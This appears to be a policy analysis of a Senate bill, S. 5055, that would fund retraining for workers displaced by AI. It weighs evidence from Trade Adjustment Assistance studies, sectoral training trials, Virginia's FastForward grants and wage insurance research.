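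An employer, a union or a job center would file a petition on behalf of a group of workers. An investigator at the Department of Labor then decided whether foreign competition had caused the layoffs. If so, everyone in the group who lost a job within a period of about three years qualified. Under the rules Congress passed in 2002, they could get:

- Up to two years of training
- Weekly payments equal to their unemployment benefits, for 26 weeks after those benefits ran out and for another 52 weeks if they were still in training
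- Half of the difference in pay if they were 50 or older and took a lower-paid job, up to $10,000 over two years
- A tax credit for 65 percent of the cost of health insurance

*Estimated Impacts for Participants in the Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) Program* (Schochet, D'Amico and colleagues, 2012) is an evaluation by the research firms Mathematica and Social Policy Research Associates for the Department of Labor. Only about half of the eligible workers used the program's main services.

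Machinists could get all of this if their jobs moved to Mexico, but not if robots replaced them. The test was also somewhat arbitrary. Some investigators approved petitions more readily than others, so two similar groups of workers from the same industry could get different answers. That supports Warner's decision not to make workers prove that they lost their jobs to AI. The Century Foundation proposed a compromise, in which TAA would cover job losses from automation and the department would keep a list of affected occupations.

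TAA lapsed in July 2022, and the department can no longer approve new groups of workers. WITA's *Trade Adjustment Assistance* (2024) called the chances of renewal "decisively dim" and described proposals to replace it with help for all displaced workers, whatever the cause. S. 5055 would do roughly that, with less income support.

Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026) lists commitment, speed and agency as the principles for any successor to those policies. Warner's fund is weak on commitment because Congress would have to approve the spending and the programs would end after five years.

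### Why two studies of TAA disagree

Schochet and colleagues compared TAA participants in 26 states with similar unemployed manufacturing workers from the same areas. Both groups had lost their jobs in 2005 or 2006. Participants spent an average of 49 weeks in education or training, and 51 percent earned a credential or degree. The other workers averaged 6 weeks, and 21 percent earned a credential or degree. Yet in the fourth year after losing their jobs, participants earned about $3,300 less than the other workers. Only 37 percent of participants who had trained for a specific occupation were working in it.

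Hyman (2018), in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, reached a much more favorable result by comparing workers whose petitions went to lenient investigators with those whose petitions went to strict ones. The department assigned petitions more or less by chance, so the two groups were similar, except that the first was more likely to get help. Hyman followed about 300,000 workers through Census Bureau records. Workers who got help gave up about $10,000 in income while they trained, but after ten years they had earned about $50,000 more in total. The yearly gain shrank over time and had disappeared by the tenth year.

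Timing explains part of the disagreement. Many of the participants Schochet and colleagues studied finished training during the 2008–09 recession, when few employers were hiring. Most of the comparison group had returned to work earlier. The study also ended after four years, which left little time for the training to benefit participants.

The comparison group may explain much of the rest. Workers choose whether to enroll in TAA, and someone with a good job offer has no reason to. Researchers can match workers by age, past earnings and location, but they can't tell who had a job offer. When Schochet and colleagues compared participants only with people who had used up their unemployment benefits, the participants were more likely to be employed, and the difference in earnings disappeared. They treat that result as an upper limit on what TAA achieved.

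Hyman's estimate deserves more weight because chance largely determined which workers got help. But it applies to borderline cases that a different investigator might have decided differently. Each worker's training cost about $10,000 a year and the extra unemployment benefits about $15,000, so two years of help cost roughly $50,000, about as much as the worker gained. Hyman estimated an annual return of 0 to 9.1 percent and considered this a low estimate, partly because the figures include people who qualified but never used the program.

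Warner's fund could pay for the training but generally not the benefits. Hyman attributes the lasting gains to the training rather than the benefits, but workers without an income might not finish two years of training.

### The ordinary federal training programs

The individual training accounts in S. 5055 would expand a system that the government has tested in a large experiment. Kenneth Fortson and colleagues reported the results in *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers* (2017). From 2011 to 2013, job centers in 28 areas randomly assigned about 36,000 adults and dislocated workers to three groups. The first group could get every service, including money for training. The second could get one-on-one help from staff but no training money, and the third could get only basic services such as job listings.

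Help from staff raised people's earnings over the next 30 months, but offering training money as well produced no clear further gain. This casts doubt on a fund that would spend heavily on training accounts. It doesn't prove that training is useless, because many people without access to the training money found another way to pay for a course, and 30 months is a short time to judge a long course. S. 5055 mentions career guidance only as something employers could buy with their grants.

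A more recent study, *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025), found more encouraging results using records from the same federal system for 2012 to 2023. It matched 108,215 periods of training with people from similar occupations who got only job-search help. In the three quarters after they left the program, trainees from occupations highly exposed to AI earned about $1,470 more per quarter than their matches. That gain was about 25% smaller than the gain for trainees from less exposed occupations.

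In a later version of the paper by Hyman and colleagues, which adds data for 2024, the gain for exposed workers rises from about $1,000 per quarter before 2020 to $3,000 in 2022–24. Most of the gain came from moving into occupations less exposed to AI, and a smaller part came from learning skills that complement AI. In the first version, trainees who aimed for AI-intensive occupations gained only about $1,040 per quarter.

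This suggests that the fund should put more money into helping people change occupations than into teaching them to use AI. Under the Senate text, sectoral partnerships could do either, since they could also run small pilots offering a portable credential in AI skills.

The 24-year-old paralegal from the law firm might be an exception. Hyman and colleagues ranked occupations by how successfully trainees left them for better-paid work that involves more AI. Legal occupations ranked first, and paralegals were the largest group among them.

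Warner's fund would probably produce smaller gains than these. Caseworkers decided who got training and may have picked the people most likely to succeed. The 28-area experiment avoided this problem by assigning people at random. The study also tracked earnings for less than a year after training. Many of the trainees had left their old jobs before ChatGPT existed, so AI had not displaced them, even if their occupations now rank as exposed to AI.

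The state of the job market may matter even more, since the gains were largest in years when employers were short of workers. The researchers suggest that a training certificate counts for more when companies have to consider people they would normally reject. If AI pushed up unemployment, the gains might shrink just as more people needed them. But a review of more than 200 evaluations by Card and colleagues found some evidence that programs work better in weak job markets, so economists have not settled the question.

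### Training for a particular industry

The best results come from sectoral programs, which train people for jobs in one industry and work with its employers to decide what to teach. MDRC, a research organization, tested four of them in the WorkAdvance trial, which randomly assigned 2,564 applicants to a program or a control group. Per Scholas, a New York nonprofit that trains people for computer support jobs, raised earnings by about a quarter in the second year, but a program in the same city that trained people for environmental cleanup and similar work produced no clear gain.

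Project QUEST, in San Antonio, helps low-income adults through longer courses, mainly for health care jobs such as nursing. In *Nine Year Gains* (2019), Anne Roder and Mark Elliott followed about 400 applicants they had randomly assigned to the program or a control group. Nine years later, the program group was earning about $5,000 a year more than the control group. The gains had not faded, unlike those in Hyman's study of TAA.

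Lawrence Katz and colleagues reviewed these trials and two others in *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (2022). The earnings gains ranged from a little over 10 percent to more than a third. They came mostly from getting people into better-paid industries and occupations rather than from getting more people into work. The programs screened applicants for basic skills and motivation, taught skills that many employers recognize, and helped with problems such as child care.

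S. 5055 would pay for similar partnerships and could pay for child care too, but it would not require the partnerships to include employers or screen applicants. Screening excludes some of the people who most need help, but a program that took everyone would probably get weaker results.

Most people in these trials had low incomes, so even a modest job in health care or technology was an improvement. A paralegal who had earned $55,000 would have less to gain, and this kind of program may better suit a classmate of hers who never found a first job.

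### Virginia's FastForward grants

The tuition rule in Warner's bill, S. 5055, comes almost word for word from the law of his own state, Virginia. In 2016 Virginia created a grant for short job-training courses, which its community colleges offer under the name FastForward. Under the Code of Virginia's *Student grants* (2016), a student pays a third of the cost at enrollment and agrees to pay another third if they don't finish.

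S. 5055 also copies much of Virginia's section on administration. The Code of Virginia's *New Economy Workforce Credential Grant Fund and Program established; administration* requires the state to collect data on each student, settle disputes between colleges and students, and recommend "modifications, interventions, and other actions." The bill would give state higher education agencies the same duties in nearly identical language.

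But the bill leaves out the part of Virginia's law that ties a college's payment to its students' results. Virginia pays a college one-third of the cost when a student finishes the course and another third when the student earns the credential, up to $4,000 in all. If the student drops out, the state pays nothing. S. 5055 would penalize a student who drops out but not the college that chose and taught the student.

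S. 5055 would also apply the rule to much longer and more expensive programs, because its grants could pay for associate and bachelor's degrees. FastForward courses usually last 6 to 12 weeks, and the student's third of the cost averages $997, so a student who drops out owes about another $1,000. A student who left a $30,000 degree program early would owe $10,000 on top of the $10,000 paid at the start. Virginia students can also use other aid, a training voucher or an employer's money to pay their share.

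In the year to June 2025, students completed their courses in 94 percent of FastForward's 18,858 enrollments and earned a credential in about 70 percent, according to the *New Economy Workforce Credential Grant Annual Report 2025* (2026) from SCHEV, Virginia's higher education council. Only 29 percent of enrollments in computing courses led to a credential.

FastForward's completion rate is probably high largely because its courses are short. Only 31 percent of students in the same colleges' longer, for-credit certificate programs earned their certificate within two years (Xu, Bird and colleagues, 2024, *Noncredit Workforce Training, Industry Credentials, and Labor Market Outcomes*). A bachelor's degree takes even longer, so FastForward's completion rate is a poor guide to how many people would finish degrees under S. 5055.

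Estimates of how much FastForward students gain vary widely:

| Source | Gain per year | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia Community College System's *FastForward Fact Sheet* (2025) | $15,958 | The average increase in students' wages |
| SCHEV | $10,025 | Median wages before and after the program |
| Xu and colleagues | About $3,900 | Students who earned a credential and students who did not |

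The first two figures count every raise as a benefit of the program, including those that came from inflation, experience or recovery from a bad year. SCHEV could match only about 28 percent of participants with wage records, and it warns against treating the matched group as representative.

Xu and colleagues studied 23,901 students who enrolled between 2016 and 2021, comparing changes in earnings for those who earned a credential with changes for those who did not. The credential raised earnings by $966 per quarter and the chance of having a job by 2.4 percentage points. This is the most reliable of the three estimates, but it measures the value of earning the credential rather than taking the course. The comparison group would include a student who learned to weld, skipped the exam and got a welding job anyway.

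Even at $3,900 a year, the extra earnings cover the cost of a typical course in a little over half a year. But the program mainly helps people move up from low-paid work. Among those who earned a credential, 17 percent worked mainly in retail before enrolling and 7 percent did afterward. The median wage for people with a new credential in health care support was $23,574, less than half what the paralegal used to earn. She would do better to look for a longer nursing program.

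### Wage insurance

Someone who has lost a good job may spend months holding out for similar pay. Wage insurance makes a lower offer easier to accept by covering part of the difference.

TAA's wage insurance was open only to workers aged 50 or older, so Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024), in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, could compare workers just old enough to qualify with others who were slightly too young. Eligible workers were more likely to have a job in the short run and earned more in total over the long run, mostly because they spent less time out of work. Hyman, Kovak and Leive also calculated that the program paid for itself, even on cautious assumptions.

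If the paralegal had been old enough to qualify and had taken a job paying $10,000 a year less, TAA's formula would have paid her $5,000 a year for two years. For each week she worked instead of claiming benefits, the government might save $400 and collect about $200 in taxes. The $10,000 in payments would cover their own cost if they got her back to work about 17 weeks sooner.

NBER's *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, a summary of the research, raises the concern that people might settle for unsuitable jobs and still have low wages after the payments end. The higher long-run earnings suggest that this usually didn't happen. An earlier study of Virginia workers, *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021), found that wage insurance and TAA training may have similar long-run effects on employment and earnings. If so, wage insurance is probably the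 better choice, because workers don't have to spend up to two years in training first.

The evidence covers people around 50, and younger workers might respond differently. Wage insurance also can't help a graduate who never found a first job, because there is no earlier wage to insure. That is a serious gap if AI mostly reduces hiring of people in their early twenties.

### Which of the fund's tools have good support

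| Tool in S. 5055 | Closest evidence | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Sectoral partnerships | WorkAdvance, Project QUEST | Strong, if employers take part and programs screen applicants |
| Wage insurance | TAA payments to workers 50 and over | Good for older workers |
| Tuition grants | FastForward | Fairly good for short courses; weak for degrees |
| Training accounts | The 28-area experiment; records of AI-exposed trainees | Mixed |
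| Grants to employers | None of these studies | Unknown |

Wage insurance and sectoral partnerships are the tools with the best evidence, but the bill guarantees money for neither. It includes wage insurance only as a possible pilot project. Congress could correct this by setting aside money for both.

The fund could also focus on the people who would find it hardest to change jobs. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* rates occupations by how well placed their workers are to find new work. Of the 34.7 million people in the occupations most exposed to AI, 23.9 million are in occupations that rate above average. Only 3.3 million are both highly exposed and poorly placed to find new work.

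If a tenth of those 3.3 million lost their jobs in a year, $6 billion would provide about $18,000 each, enough for a substantial training course and some living costs. But the priority rules in S. 5055 don't account for savings or other advantages that make it easier to change jobs.

### If AI takes the next job too

Retraining depends on the new job lasting, which AI makes less certain. A paralegal might spend two years learning medical billing and then find that software has taken over that work too. A columnist in the Miami Herald complained that advice about "reskilling" is usually too vague to help someone who has just been laid off, and that "learn a trade" is not a complete answer either.

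The TAA results lend some support to this doubt. Hyman attributes the fading gains to skills that became obsolete. If a worker gained $10,000 a year at first and the gain fell evenly to zero over ten years, the total would be about $50,000. If AI made the skills obsolete in five years, the total would be $25,000, half the cost of two years of training and benefits.

The value of a cheap, short course depends much less on how long the higher earnings last. A FastForward course costs about $3,000 in total, so a credential that raised earnings by $3,900 a year would be worth getting even if the increase lasted only two years. Long courses make sense mainly for work that people have good reason to think will last, such as nursing.

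But it is hard to predict which work will last. In 2016 the White House Council of Economic Advisers expected 1.3 million truck drivers to face competition from self-driving vehicles by 2026. Virginia still projects about 6,500 openings a year for heavy-truck drivers. Truck driving is FastForward's most popular course, and credentials in transportation bring its largest gains, $1,851 per quarter. Someone who avoided truck driving in 2016 because of that forecast could have missed a decade of good pay. But the forecast may only have been early, and a driver who qualifies today faces more risk.

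The case for income support is that it doesn't require predicting which occupations will survive. It helps people cover their rent while they train, look for work or move. It would be the better choice if AI eliminated jobs faster than employers created new ones, because training would mostly determine who got the remaining jobs. The country is not in that position. Unemployment is at 4 percent, hospitals are still looking for nurses, and training can fill jobs that would otherwise stay empty.

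Income support also has weaknesses. Schochet and colleagues found that TAA's payments did not fully make up for what participants lost by staying out of work, and that people who took the payments without training did worse than those who trained. But Hyman found no sign that TAA led workers to delay looking for a job, a common objection to generous benefits.

The evidence favors offering both training and income support, as TAA did and as Equitable Growth recommends. Wyden's wage security bill could provide the income support that Warner's fund mostly leaves out. For an older worker who could do another job right away, wage insurance would probably be better than long training or long-term benefits.
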